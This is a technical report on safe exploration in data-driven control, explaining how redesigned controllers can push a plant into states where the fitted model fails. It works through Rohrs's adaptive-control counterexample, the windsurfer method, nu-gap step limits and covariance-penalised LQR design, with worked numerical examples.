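# Safe exploration in data-driven control: keeping each new experiment close to states already observed

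## How a new controller can leave the data it was designed from

Data-driven control is the branch of control engineering concerned with designing controllers from recorded measurements of a system, with little or no physics-based model. It includes older fields such as adaptive control, in which a controller retunes itself while the system runs, and it overlaps with reinforcement learning. The measurements come from experiments on the system itself, each of which needs a controller to run it. Safe exploration is the problem of choosing that controller so that the experiment yields new information without wrecking the system.

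The state is the set of quantities that describe the system at a given moment, such as the position and speed of a car on a straight road. The input is what the controller applies, such as the throttle setting. In feedback control, the controller computes the input from measurements of the state, and the system and controller form a closed loop. The simplest feedback law is linear, $u = Kx$, where $x$ is the state, $u$ is the input and $K$ is a row of numbers called the gain.

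Design from data often takes two steps. First, system identification fits a mathematical model to the recorded states and inputs. If the model is linear, $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + w_k$ where $w_k$ is noise, least squares finds the $A$ and $B$ that minimise the total squared error in predicting each next state. The designer then computes a controller for that model, commonly the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the linear feedback that minimises a weighted sum of squared states and inputs. Designing the controller as if the identified model were exactly true is called certainty equivalence. Åström noted in *Adaptive Control* (1989) that practically every adaptive algorithm in use in the 1980s worked this way.

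The recorded inputs and states must have enough independent variation to determine the model, a condition called persistent excitation. Engineers usually meet this condition by adding a small random probing signal to the input. If the input is always the same linear function of the state, no fit can separate their effects.

### From data to controller and back

*Data-conforming data-driven control* (Ramadan, Toler and Anitescu, 2024) describes a circularity in this procedure. Engineers run the first experiment with an initial controller known to be locally stabilising, fit a model to the data, use the model to design a new controller, and run that controller on the real plant. The new controller changes the state-input distribution (how often each combination of state and input occurs), which is called distribution shift. But the model was fitted to data from the old distribution, and those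 data contain little or no evidence about regions that only the new controller visits, so using the model to control the plant can make the model wrong.

If a system is truly linear, it does not matter whether a new controller takes it away from the data used in the design. The same $A$ and $B$ hold everywhere, so data from any region of the state space will do. Real systems tend to be approximately linear around the conditions they were built for, with unmodeled nonlinearity further out.

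Some standard precautions don't solve this problem. In a nonlinear system, persistent excitation ensures only that a linear model can be computed; how good the model is still depends on where the data came from. Robust design looks for one controller that stabilises every model in a ball around the estimate. Ramadan and colleagues object that the ball also comes from the old data. Once the robust controller moves the plant to new states, identifying the model again might produce a different ball, and the guarantee covers only the first one. Collecting a long batch of data before each redesign, instead of adapting continuously, doesn't help either, because the shift to new states happens when the controller is switched.

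### A system with two states

The effect is visible in a system small enough to work by hand. Ramadan and colleagues simulate

$$x_{1,k+1} = 0.98\,x_{1,k} + 0.1\,x_{2,k} + \tfrac{1}{9}x_{2,k}^2 + w_{1,k}$$

$$x_{2,k+1} = 0.95\,x_{2,k} + 0.1\,u_k + w_{2,k}$$

The noise terms have variances 0.4 and 0.1. The input acts directly on $x_2$ and affects $x_1$ only through $x_2$. The designer fits a linear model, which cannot represent the term $x_2^2/9$.

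The omitted quadratic term matters more as $x_2$ grows in magnitude. Its size relative to the linear term $0.1x_2$ is $|x_2|/0.9$. The omitted term is a third of the modelled one at $x_2 = 0.3$, equal to it at $0.9$, and more than three times as large at $3$, where it is 1.0 against 0.3. To pull $x_1$ down, a controller makes $x_2$ negative so that $0.1x_2$ pushes $x_1$ down, but the quadratic term still pushes it up. Below $x_2 = -0.9$ the quadratic term is the larger of the two, so the controller's correction pushes $x_1$ up.

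The initial controller has the gain $[-0.2, -9.0]$ plus a probing signal of variance 0.5. It holds $x_2$ on a very short leash. One of the certainty-equivalent redesigns that Ramadan and colleagues print has the gain $[-0.50, -2.03]$, which reacts more to $x_1$ and much less to $x_2$. To see what the swap does to the distribution, take the linear part alone. In steady operation the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the state (variances on the diagonal) satisfies the Lyapunov equation

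$$\Sigma = (A+BK)\,\Sigma\,(A+BK)^\top + W + BVB^\top,$$

where $W$ is the noise covariance and $V$ the variance of the probing signal. In words: one more step of the closed loop, with its fresh noise, must leave the spread of the states as it was. Here $W + BVB^\top$ is diagonal with entries 0.4 and 0.105, and the equation reduces to three linear equations in three unknowns. The solutions, and what follows from them, are own arithmetic:

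| Own arithmetic | Initial gain $[-0.2, -9.0]$ | Redesigned gain $[-0.50, -2.03]$ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of $x_1$ | 3.03 | 2.39 |
| Standard deviation of $x_2$ | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Standard deviation of the input | 3.01 | 1.35 |
| Share of steps with $x_2$ beyond ±0.9 (Gaussian noise) | 0.7% | 17% |

On the linear model, the redesigned controller looks better because it keeps $x_1$ closer to zero with less than half the input effort. The tradeoff is that $x_2$ swings about twice as far, which does little harm in the linear model, but the real system is nonlinear in $x_2$.

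The quadratic term can then turn a wider swing into a runaway. If $x_1$ drifts up and stays there for a while, the redesigned controller settles $x_2$ near $-0.2x_1$. For $x_1$ above about 4.6, it therefore holds $x_2$ below $-0.9$, where the correction has the wrong sign. The natural decay of $x_1$, 2% per step, still brings it back until $x_1 \approx 9.2$, where the upward push equals the decay. Beyond that threshold, $x_1$ climbs, the controller drives $x_2$ further negative, and the quadratic term grows. The redesign moves this threshold to within four standard deviations, from nearly 150 ($x_1 \approx 449$) under the initial controller. (Both thresholds are again this report's own calculations, with the noise set to zero.) Fewer than a quarter of the simulated runs with certainty-equivalent redesigns stayed bounded.

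The designer probably could not have detected the quadratic term from the first data set, even by adding a term in $x_2^2$ to the least-squares fit. With 500 samples under the initial controller, the number that Ramadan and colleagues use, the standard error of its coefficient would be roughly 0.18, and the true coefficient is 0.11. The same number of samples with the wider spread of the redesigned loop would cut the error to about 0.05, if the loop ran that long without failing. The samples that would reveal the term therefore lie mostly in the region where it is dangerous.

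### Rohrs's counterexample

Control theory met a version of this problem forty years earlier. Around 1980 several groups proved that adaptive controllers were globally stable, but the proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, its number of poles minus its number of zeros. (Poles set a system's natural modes of response, and zeros shape how strongly the input drives them.) No one knows the relative degree of a physical plant, because every plant has fast dynamics that the model leaves out. Charles Rohrs, then a doctoral student at MIT, studied what happens when the assumption fails. In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) reported that the loop can go unstable, and in their simulations it did so with disturbances of a few millionths. Two colleagues pointed out errors in those simulations.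 *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) is the corrected version and the one to use.

Their plant has the transfer function

$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}.$$

The designer models the first factor, a slow lag with a time constant of one second, and omits the second factor, a pair of heavily damped poles about fifteen times faster. The omitted factor has a gain of one for slow signals, so slow experiments barely show it. The controller computes $u = k_y y + k_r r$ from the output $y$ and the reference signal $r$, and keeps adjusting the two gains so that the plant's output follows that of a first-order reference model. Each gain changes at a rate proportional to the product of the signal it multiplies and the error, which is the difference between plant output and model output.

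If the signal and the error both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, their product generally has a constant part, which the adjustment law keeps integrating. In one run, Rohrs and colleagues used a reference of $0.3 + 1.85\sin 16.1t$. At 16.1 radians per second, the omitted poles bring the phase lag of the loop to 180°, which turns corrective feedback into reinforcement. The plant cannot follow the reference model at that frequency, so the error keeps a sine component and the gains grow steadily until the loop reinforces its own oscillation and diverges. With a sine at 8 radians per second, where the lag is 133°, the simulation stayed stable.

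The second route to instability can occur at any frequency. With a constant reference of 2.0 and a disturbance of $0.5\sin 8t$ on the measured output, the output appeared to settle while $k_y$ drifted until the loop became unstable. Rohrs and colleagues argued that any persistent sinusoidal disturbance, however small, would eventually do this, and that the time to failure would be inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance's size. By that rule, a disturbance a hundred thousand times smaller takes ten billion times as long, which makes the claim much less alarming for tiny disturbances than the 1982 runs had suggested. Still, they concluded that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs".

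Karl Johan Åström, of the Lund Institute of Technology, replied in *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984) that the explanation lay in the signals, and he gave persistent excitation the major role. A constant reference can determine only one parameter, and this controller adjusts two. For slow signals the plant is a gain of 2, so every pair with $k_y + k_r = 0.5$ reproduces a constant reference. A disturbance can push the gains along that line without visibly changing the average output. This drift is harmless on the first-order model, where the loop is stable for any negative $k_y$, but the full plant loses stability near $k_y = -17$ (own calculation, from the closed loop's characteristic polynomial). On this view the remedy is a reference that varies enough to determine both gains, at frequencies low enough to avoid exciting the omitted poles.

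I think Åström's explanation of the drift is the better one, but it doesn't rescue the algorithms as their designers had presented them, because a regulator often has to hold a constant setpoint for months. Later theory partly supports each side. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) summarises a result that the adaptive system stays bounded if the excitation is large compared with the disturbance. Without such excitation, for a class of systems and disturbances, some signals drive a gain to minus infinity. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved boundedness for any reference input, for a class of omitted dynamics that includes Rohrs's. Their proof relies on projection, an algorithm that keeps the adapted gains inside a fixed range.

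Excitation also determines which controller the adaptation reaches. In 1989 Åström worked through an example with a single adjustable gain whose correct value is 1. The model includes the plant's pole at 1 radian per second but omits its second pole at 16. Under one common adjustment rule, a sine command at 3.9 radians per second leads to a gain of 21.5, and at 4.1 the equilibrium is unstable. Another rule gives a gain of 1.06 at 3.9 radians per second and 1.07 at 4.1. Whether the omitted pole matters therefore depends on the signal and the rule.

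Ramadan and colleagues describe their concern as the analogue of Rohrs's, with unmodeled nonlinearity in place of unmodeled high-frequency dynamics. The danger lies at states that the data don't cover rather than at frequencies that the model doesn't cover. Åström's remedy is less suited to this problem. A probing signal can excite the slow dynamics while avoiding high frequencies, but probing in the two-state system widens the spread of $x_2$, which increases the effect of the quadratic term.

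### What "safe" can mean

In this literature, a "safe" experiment can mean at least three things. The weakest requirement is that the states stay bounded. Ramadan and colleagues use it in their simulations, where they count a run as stable if neither state goes beyond 50 in 2,000 steps. This criterion detects states that grow without limit, but it would miss a motor that overheats when a state reaches 10.

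A stricter requirement is that the system never violates its constraints. These are limits on states and inputs that define the operating envelope, the range within which the system is currently allowed to run. Under Gaussian noise, no controller can guarantee that the constraints will always hold, because every step carries some small chance of an arbitrarily large disturbance. Methods that do guarantee it therefore assume a hard limit on the disturbance, and the guarantee holds only if the disturbance stays within that limit.

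The remaining option is to allow rare violations, capping either their probability or their expected number or penalty. Take the limit $|x_2| \le 0.9$ in the two-state system. On the linear figures above, the initial controller breaks it at about 13 steps in 2,000. That controller is safe if the states only need to stay bounded, or if violations are allowed at up to 1% of steps, but unsafe if the limit must never be broken. The redesigned controller breaks the limit at 17% of steps, well over the 1% allowance, even before the quadratic term is included. A claim that a method "guarantees safety" therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these requirements it refers to, and over how many steps.

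There are four main ways to make the next experiment safe. The oldest is to start from a controller that works, change it in small steps, and check the loop after each step. Data-conforming control, proposed by Ramadan and colleagues, penalises the difference between the state-input distribution predicted for the new controller and the distribution in the data. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its controller (called a policy) by trial and reward, limits how far each update may move the policy and how much harm the new policy may cause on average. The most demanding methods explicitly bound the model's error and move only where that bound proves that the constraints will hold.

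## Changing the controller in small steps

Around 1990, a group of control theorists including Brian Anderson, Robert Kosut, Wee Sit Lee, Iven Mareels, Robert Bitmead and Michel Gevers developed iterative identification and control, a slower alternative to continuous adaptation. The engineer repeats the cycle of identification and redesign but keeps each controller fixed for a whole experiment, whereas the gains in Rohrs's adaptive loops changed at every instant. This gives the engineer time to see how the loop behaves, and the engineer can restore the previous controller if the new one performs badly.

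Controller changes are kept small because every identified model is approximate, and its errors depend on the controller that ran during the experiment. In *A model reference approach to safe controller changes in iterative identification*, Lecchini, Lanzon and Anderson (2006) argue that if the new controller is close enough to the old one, the real closed loop can change only a little, so a model that reproduced the old loop should come close to reproducing the new one. After a large change, this reason for trusting the model's predictions no longer applies.

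### A good fit under one controller only

An identified model is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, and an adaptive algorithm may select a controller outside that range. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, counts this among the reasons why practitioners are right to distrust adaptive control. Alternating between identification and redesign doesn't remove the danger, because the engineer judges the model's fit with the present controller in the loop. If that controller is slow, the loop contains little high-frequency signal, so a model can fit the data and still be badly wrong at high frequencies. Redesigning for a quicker response then raises the loop gain at exactly those frequencies. Dehghani, Lanzon and Anderson (2004), in *An H∞ algorithm for the windsurfer approach to adaptive robust control*, warn that the new controller can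 destabilise the real plant even when the model predicts excellent performance.

Suppose an engineer models a plant as $1/(s+1)$, a lag of one second, while the real plant also has the two fast poles from Rohrs's example, $229/(s^2+30s+229)$. The controller multiplies the difference between reference and output by a gain $K$. At $K=1$, the step responses of the modelled and real loops differ by at most 0.09 as they rise to a final value of 0.5, and they practically coincide after one second. With some measurement noise, most engineers would accept that fit. In the model, every positive gain is stable and a higher gain gives a faster response, so the engineer might choose $K=100$. But the real loop is unstable above $K\approx 34$. At $K=100$ it oscillates at 24 radians per second, and the amplitude nearly triples every quarter of a second (own calculations).

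A three-state example in *Incremental Data Driven Transfer Identification* (2026) has the same outcome. A controller that places the model's poles at −0.5, 0.5 and 0.75 gives the true system a pole at 1.84, so in discrete time one component of the state grows by 84% at every step.

If the engineer in the first example had tried $K=10$ before $K=100$, the output would have overshot by about a third, although the model predicts no overshoot. The loop would still have been stable, because a gain of 10 is well below the stability limit of 34.

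### The windsurfer method

The windsurfer method looks for such discrepancies on purpose. Kosut (2001), in *Iterative Adaptive Control*, traces the name to his own attempts to learn the sport in Tahiti in 1984, after a first visit to Anderson in Canberra. The two later speculated that a learner begins with weak, slow corrections and tightens them as the behaviour of the board becomes familiar. For a controller, the counterpart is bandwidth, roughly the highest frequency at which the output still follows the reference. Lee, Anderson and colleagues (1993), in *A new approach to adaptive robust control*, turned the idea into a procedure for stable plants. In the later version by Dehghani and colleagues, which also covers unstable ones, it runs as follows:

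1. Start from a controller that stabilises the plant at low bandwidth. A safe choice is a tenth of the frequency of the model's lowest resonance.
2. With that controller running, vary the reference, record the response, and fit a model that reproduces the closed loop.
3. Using this model, design a controller with 10% more bandwidth.
4. Connect it, and compare the measured closed-loop response with the one the model predicts.
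5. If the two agree, go back to step 3 and keep the model. If they don't, restore the last controller that passed and go back to step 2. Stop when the loop is fast enough, or when a fresh model allows no further increase.

Step 5 requires a definition of "agree", and earlier versions left much of it to the designer's judgement. They also shaped only the response from reference to output, so a loop could track its reference perfectly on the model and still amplify disturbances or require very large inputs. Dehghani and colleagues replace the design step with H-infinity optimisation, which finds the controller that minimises the largest gain, over all frequencies, of a chosen set of closed-loop responses. The designer first sets three limits: how far the modelled loop may depart from the target response, how much it may amplify a disturbance at the plant's input, and how much input a reference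 signal may require. The optimisation returns a number, $\gamma$, and the design meets its specification if $\gamma$ is no larger than the first limit.

A second number measures the mismatch between the real loop and the modelled one. It covers four responses, from the reference and an input disturbance to the plant's output and input. For a plant with one input and one output it reduces to

$$\Big(|C| + \frac{1}{|C|}\Big)\,\big|T_{\text{measured}} - T_{\text{modelled}}\big|,$$

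taken at its largest over all frequencies, where $C$ is the controller and $T$ the response from reference to output. One ordinary tracking experiment is enough to estimate it. With both numbers the engineer can tell two kinds of trouble apart. A growing mismatch means that the model is out of date, and identification should start again. If $\gamma$ exceeds its limit even with a fresh model, the specification itself is out of reach. Anderson and Dehghani (2007), in *Historical, generic and current challenges of adaptive control*, point out that any adaptive method has to cope with unachievable objectives, since nobody can know in advance what an unknown plant permits.

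Dehghani and colleagues tried the procedure on a simulated robot arm with lightly damped resonances near 3, 12 and 31 radians per second and a pair of zeros in the right half of the complex plane, which limit the achievable closed-loop bandwidth. White noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 corrupted the measured output. The first controller had a bandwidth of 0.1 radians per second, and the first identified model had a mismatch of 0.468. They used that model until the bandwidth reached 1.0, where the mismatch rose to 0.470. They then discarded that controller, went back to the one at 0.98, and identified the arm again, this time adding small sine waves near the three resonances that the first model had located. The second model had a mismatch of 0.26 and lasted until 8.2 radians per second, where both tests failed. The third model allowed a bandwidth of 11.2, beyond which $\gamma$ would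 have passed its limit of 0.1. Over three identifications and about fifty 10% steps, the bandwidth grew by a factor of 112.

Lee, Anderson and colleagues (1995), in *On some key issues in the windsurfer approach to adaptive robust control*, had reached 12 radians per second on the same arm with the older design method. But Dehghani and colleagues calculated that the mismatch of that final loop was 2.15, compared with 0.26 for theirs. At 3 radians per second, where the arm has its first resonance and the older design was still using its first model, the mismatch was 13.3. The newer version therefore gives up 7% of the bandwidth for a loop that behaves as designed. These results come from one simulated linear arm, and the threshold for the mismatch is generous. Dehghani and colleagues concede that 0.47 may not look small, and explain that a generic test signal doesn't excite unknown resonances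 well.

The order of the steps has a weakness, because measuring the mismatch requires data from the real plant with the new controller already connected. Until those data arrive, the plant's only protection is the small size of the change.

### What a fall is worth

Kosut advises the learner to "Fall Often". He suggests that the "few instants just before falling may provide some new information" about the next increment of bandwidth, whereas a beginner who never overreaches learns nothing about faster manoeuvres. Lee, Anderson and colleagues give a formal counterpart in *On robust performance improvement through the windsurfer approach to adaptive robust control*, where the method can improve the loop for a stable plant if the deterioration caused by a wider bandwidth stands out clearly enough from the noise. Testing a controller with a slightly excessive bandwidth is therefore useful, because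 its errors are large enough to measure.

*The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) describes the redesign of a mill's controller. The engineers tried a controller intended to extend the bandwidth, then rejected it. Because it was designed to extend the bandwidth, however, an experiment with it in the loop gave more informative data than the earlier experiments. The model built from those data led to the controller that the mill accepted.

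Kosut's own falls did little harm, since the air and water were both 80 degrees Fahrenheit and there was little wind. The mill could also survive a disappointing trial. The analogy is much weaker for a plant where the first failure does lasting damage. The engineer of such a plant needs to know, before switching controllers, how large a change the loop can tolerate.

### How far a controller may move

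The 10% step is a rule of thumb. Control theorist Glenn Vinnicombe's $\nu$-gap metric measures the step in a way that a theorem connects to stability. At each frequency, the distance between two single-input, single-output controllers $C_0$ and $C_1$ is

$$\kappa = \frac{|C_1 - C_0|}{\sqrt{(1+|C_0|^2)(1+|C_1|^2)}},$$

a number between 0 and 1. The $\nu$-gap is the largest value of $\kappa$ over all frequencies, provided that the two controllers pass a check on their unstable poles and phase; if they fail it, the gap is 1 by definition, as Sala (2022) explains for the equivalent case of two plants. The margin of the loop formed by plant $P$ and controller $C_0$ has a similar form,

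$$\rho = \frac{|1 + PC_0|}{\sqrt{(1+|P|^2)(1+|C_0|^2)}},$$

and its smallest value over all frequencies is the stability margin $b$. It shrinks to zero as the loop approaches instability. Vinnicombe proved that if $C_0$ stabilises a linear plant with margin $b$, any controller closer to $C_0$ than $b$ also stabilises that plant, and the new margin is at least $b$ minus the gap.

For the plant $1/(s+1)$ with gain 1, $\rho^2 = (\omega^2+4)/(2\omega^2+4)$, where $\omega$ is the frequency. This falls from 1 at low frequencies towards 1/2 at high ones, so $b = 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. The distance between gains 1 and 2 is $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$, which is less than $b$, so doubling the gain is safe. The theorem guarantees a margin of at least 0.39 afterwards, and the actual margin is 0.45. Every higher gain passes the same test, because the distance from gain 1 approaches 0.71 without reaching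 it. This agrees with the fact that no positive gain can destabilise a first-order plant like this one.

With the two fast poles added back, the margin at gain 1 is 0.65. Gain 100 lies 0.70 away and fails the test, as it should. The engineer can still go a long way in stages:

| Own arithmetic: present gain | Stability margin $b$ | Largest gain that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 12.8 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 20 |
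| 20 | 0.012 | 26 |

The permitted steps shrink as the loop nears its true limit at 34. A fixed percentage would not shrink with them.

However, these margins come from the true plant, which the engineer doesn't have. Lecchini and colleagues use the model, plus a known bound on the mismatch between the real and the modelled loop under the present controller. If $\rho_0$ is the margin of the modelled loop and the mismatch is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it, then any controller that stabilises the model and lies within $(\alpha-\varepsilon)\rho_0$ of the present one leaves the real loop with a margin of at least $(1-\alpha)\rho_0$, at every frequency. The engineer chooses $\alpha$, the share of the margin that the change may use up. In the running example, $\varepsilon$ peaks at about 0.33. With $\alpha = 0.7$, the largest gain this condition allows, starting from gain 1, is about 1.8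 rather than 12.8 (own calculation). The first step is far smaller because the engineer doesn't know the two fast poles, even though the model fits well.

The controller the engineer wants will often lie outside this range. Lecchini, Lanzon and Anderson, in *Safe adaptive controller changes based on reference model adjustments*, propose aiming for an intermediate closed loop, a blend of the present response and the desired one, whose controller lies within the range. The engineer switches to that controller and repeats the calculation until no further safe move towards the goal remains, then identifies a new model. Unlike the 10% rule, this method gives a guarantee before each switch, but the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the bound $\varepsilon$, which the engineer has to estimate from finite, noisy data.

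The test also applies when the plant changes and the controller stays fixed. In an example from MathWorks, whose software computes both quantities, the margin is 0.196 and the two plants are 0.139 apart. A sharper form of the theorem guarantees a remaining margin of at least about 0.06, and the actual margin is 0.10. The test is conservative here, as it was with the gain of 2.

### Small steps in gain, large steps in state

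All these results concern linear plants, where doubling a signal only doubles the response. The effects of the omitted dynamics depend on frequency, so they appear gradually if an engineer widens the bandwidth slowly. The effects of an unmodeled nonlinearity depend on amplitude, and a modest change of gain can drive the system to larger states even if it makes the linear loop more robust.

The two-state system with the omitted term $x_2^2/9$ makes a good test. Its redesign moves the gain from $[-0.2, -9.0]$ to $[-0.50, -2.03]$, a distance of 0.385. The margin of the initial loop, computed from the linear part alone, is only 0.059, so the test forbids the jump. But it permits the same move in four steps:

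| Own arithmetic: gain | Margin on the linear part | Distance to the next gain | $x_1$ above which the real system runs away |
|---|---|---|---|
| $[-0.2, -9.0]$ | 0.059 | 0.052 | 449 |
| $[-0.25, -6.2]$ | 0.108 | 0.096 | 153 |
| $[-0.35, -4.0]$ | 0.192 | 0.121 | 41 |
| $[-0.4, -2.7]$ | 0.296 | 0.128 | 19 |
| $[-0.50, -2.03]$ | 0.387 | | 9.2 |

Each distance is smaller than the margin beside it, so every switch passes. By the linear measure, the last of the five controllers is the most robust, with more than six times the margin of the first, but the runaway threshold falls by a factor of almost fifty. At $[-0.4, -2.7]$ the threshold is still about seven standard deviations of $x_1$ away, and a trial of 2,000 steps would very probably finish without a runaway. The final switch brings the threshold within four standard deviations.

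In the iterative approach, the engineer identifies a new linear model after each change to the controller. Each model only has to describe the plant at the amplitudes that the present controller produces, so no single linear model has to hold everywhere. *Data-driven stabilization of an oscillating flow with LTI controllers* (2024) applies this to a simulated fluid flow that, without control, settles into a self-sustained oscillation, which is a nonlinear phenomenon. The procedure injects a test signal into the oscillating flow, fits a linear model, designs a linear controller for it, and adds that controller to the one already running. The flow settles into a weaker oscillation, and the procedure repeats from there.

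So repeated linear design can work on a nonlinear plant. In the flow, however, every successful step makes the oscillation smaller and brings the system closer to the equilibrium, where a linear model is most accurate. The redesigns of the two-state system instead move it towards larger $x_2$, where the linear model is less accurate. Re-identification helps there only if the loop keeps working long enough in the new region to supply the data. Gap theory has a nonlinear version, including a form that holds for signals within a limited region, but to use that form the engineer has to show that the signals stay in that region. Data-conforming control addresses the difficulty more directly, by penalising distribution shift.

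### Testing a controller before it runs

Kosut describes a way to reject a controller without connecting it to the plant. He calls the idea unfalsification and credits it to Michael Safonov and Tung-Ching Tsao. The engineer takes inputs $u$ and outputs $y$ recorded under any controller. For a candidate $C$ that acts on the difference between reference and output, the engineer computes the reference that would have made $C$ produce these data, $\tilde r = y + C^{-1}u$. If $y$ follows $\tilde r$ less closely than the specification requires, the engineer rejects the candidate. The calculation needs no model of the plant.

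In Kosut's simulation, the plant is a first-order lag behind a dead band, a nonlinearity that blocks small inputs. The controller starts as a very weak integrator, and the method retunes it over four rounds at a low target bandwidth and four more at ten times that bandwidth. Kosut reports that the method works very well with and without the dead band. This is encouraging, but a dead band is a mild test because its relative effect shrinks as signals grow. Holding the output at 1 takes an input of 7.5, of which the dead band removes 1.5 (own calculation). Kosut also notes that a candidate controller that passes has only not been disproved, and that the only remaining way to learn more is to run it.

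Work from 2025 and 2026 tries to get more from the same records. *UQ-ACE* (2026) starts from a running controller and batches of data from other controllers that engineers have already tried within an admissible envelope. It looks for the controller closest to the running one that meets the performance specification, and each candidate must pass a stability test before its trial. The test accounts for the uncertainty that remains in a sparse nonlinear model built from the data. The first data set cannot determine the coefficient of a term like $x_2^2/9$. If the method's list of possible model terms includes this quadratic term, the wide uncertainty in its coefficient should block the dangerous redesigns.

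*Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric* (2026) estimates the $\nu$-gap between two linear plants, including the check on unstable poles and phase, directly from input and output records, without a model. The paper claims its method is the first to do so. An engineer could use the method to tell whether a plant has changed too much since the last controller was accepted.

The strongest of these tests comes with a proof for nonlinear systems. *Data-driven stabilization of polynomial systems using density functions* (2025) considers plants whose dynamics are polynomials with unknown coefficients, and gives conditions under which the data are enough to prove that a given controller stabilises every such plant consistent with them. The proof is a single energy-like function that decreases along the trajectories of all those plants, from any starting state. This requirement is so strict that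 a discrete-time counterpart would have to reject all five gains in the last table, even the initial one, because under each gain the system runs away beyond some value of $x_1$.

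## Keeping states and inputs statistically close to past data

Data-conforming control limits the shift in the state-input distribution rather than the change in gain. Ramadan and colleagues, of Argonne National Laboratory, add the predicted shift to the objective that the design minimises. They accept that very small gain steps would also limit the shift, but object that the size of a step is hard to relate to the shift it causes, and that such a slow procedure might not keep up with a plant whose dynamics change.

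### The spread of the states as a design variable

The LQR cost is the average of $x^\top Qx + u^\top Ru$ in steady operation, with the weights in the matrices $Q$ and $R$. The usual way to find the best gain doesn't involve the spread of the states. For states with zero mean, however, the average depends only on their covariance $\Sigma$:

$$J = \mathrm{tr}(Q\Sigma) + \mathrm{tr}(RK\Sigma K^\top),$$

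plus a constant for the probing signal. Here tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The designer can therefore search over $\Sigma$ and $K$ together, provided that $\Sigma$ satisfies the Lyapunov equation, which makes it the steady-state covariance under $K$.

In this form the problem is not convex, because $K$ and $\Sigma$ multiply each other. Ramadan and colleagues use a standard remedy. They define $L = K\Sigma$, search over $\Sigma$ and $L$, and recover the gain at the end as $K = L\Sigma^{-1}$. They also relax two equations to inequalities:

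$$Z_0 \succeq L\Sigma^{-1}L^\top, \qquad \Sigma \succeq (A\Sigma+BL)\,\Sigma^{-1}(A\Sigma+BL)^\top + W + BVB^\top.$$

The sign $\succeq$ means that the left side minus the right side has no negative eigenvalue. An algebraic identity, the Schur complement, turns each inequality into a condition on a larger matrix in which the unknowns appear only linearly. The first becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix} Z_0 & L \\ L^\top & \Sigma \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

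Minimising $\mathrm{tr}(Q\Sigma)+\mathrm{tr}(RZ_0)$ under such conditions is a semidefinite program, which is convex, so standard software can find its global optimum. The matrices $A$, $B$ and $W$ come from the least-squares fit. Without any penalty, the second inequality holds with equality at the optimum, so the relaxation changes nothing and the result is the ordinary LQR gain.

### Penalising a change in the state covariance

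Once $\Sigma$ is an unknown in the problem, the designer can compare it with the covariance of the recorded states, $\Sigma_{\text{data}}$. The strictest option is to require $\Sigma = \Sigma_{\text{data}}$, but this may have no solution, and if it has one, every later experiment will visit the same states as the first. Allowing a margin around $\Sigma_{\text{data}}$ would relax the requirement. Ramadan and colleagues instead test a penalty equal to $\gamma'$ times the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two matrices. A larger $\gamma'$ keeps $\Sigma$ closer to $\Sigma_{\text{data}}$.

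They tested it on the two-state system with the omitted term $x_2^2/9$. In each repetition, they recorded 500 samples under the initial controller, redesigned the controller once, and ran the new one for 2,000 steps. For each weight, the table gives the share of stable runs among 1,000 repetitions and one reported gain. They label two gains with the weight 100, but the order shows that the last belongs to 1,000. The standard deviations, computed from the linear part of the system, and the noise-free runaway thresholds are this report's own calculations.

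| Weight $\gamma'$ | Gain | Std. dev. of $x_1$ | Std. dev. of $x_2$ | Std. dev. of input | $x_1$ above which the system runs away | Stable runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial controller | $[-0.2, -9.0]$ | 3.03 | 0.33 | 3.01 | 449 | not reported |
| 0 | $[-0.50, -2.03]$ | 2.39 | 0.65 | 1.35 | 9.2 | 23.4% |
| 20 | $[-0.18, -2.31]$ | 2.84 | 0.50 | 1.31 | 58 | 83.7% |
| 100 | $[-0.18, -3.05]$ | 2.89 | 0.45 | 1.49 | 88 | 93.2% |
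| 1,000 | $[-0.21, -4.42]$ | 2.92 | 0.40 | 1.82 | 120 | 98.5% |

The penalised designs still improve on the initial controller. Even at the highest weight, the printed gain needs 40% less input than the initial one and holds $x_1$ slightly closer to zero. Compared with the unpenalised design, it keeps most of the reduction in input but loses most of the improvement in the control of $x_1$.

The penalty achieves this indirectly, mainly by discouraging tighter control of $x_1$. The entries of a covariance matrix have different scales, and the penalty adds up their differences without rescaling them. Between the initial controller and the unpenalised redesign, the squared distance is 13.3. The smaller variance of $x_1$ accounts for 91% of it, and the larger variance of $x_2$, which is the dangerous change, for less than 1% (own calculation). Discouraging tight control of $x_1$ happens to help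 here because such control requires wide swings of $x_2$. Measuring $x_2$ in other units would change how much each variance contributes to the distance, and therefore the design.

The printed gains also can't explain the failures. With the gain printed for weight 20, the runaway threshold lies about 20 standard deviations from zero, so runs should almost never diverge, yet 16% did. Those runs must have had other gains, probably because of sampling error in $\Sigma_{\text{data}}$. Ramadan and colleagues describe this matrix with the Wishart distribution, which assumes independent samples and would give the variance of $x_1$ a standard error of about 6%. But $x_1$ changes so slowly that 500 consecutive samples estimate its variance only about as well as 11 independent ones, which raises the standard error to roughly 40% (own calculation). When the data understate the spread of $x_1$, the penalty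 favours a controller that holds $x_1$ more tightly than the initial one did, which makes $x_2$ swing more widely. A longer first experiment would probably improve safety here as much as a higher weight would.

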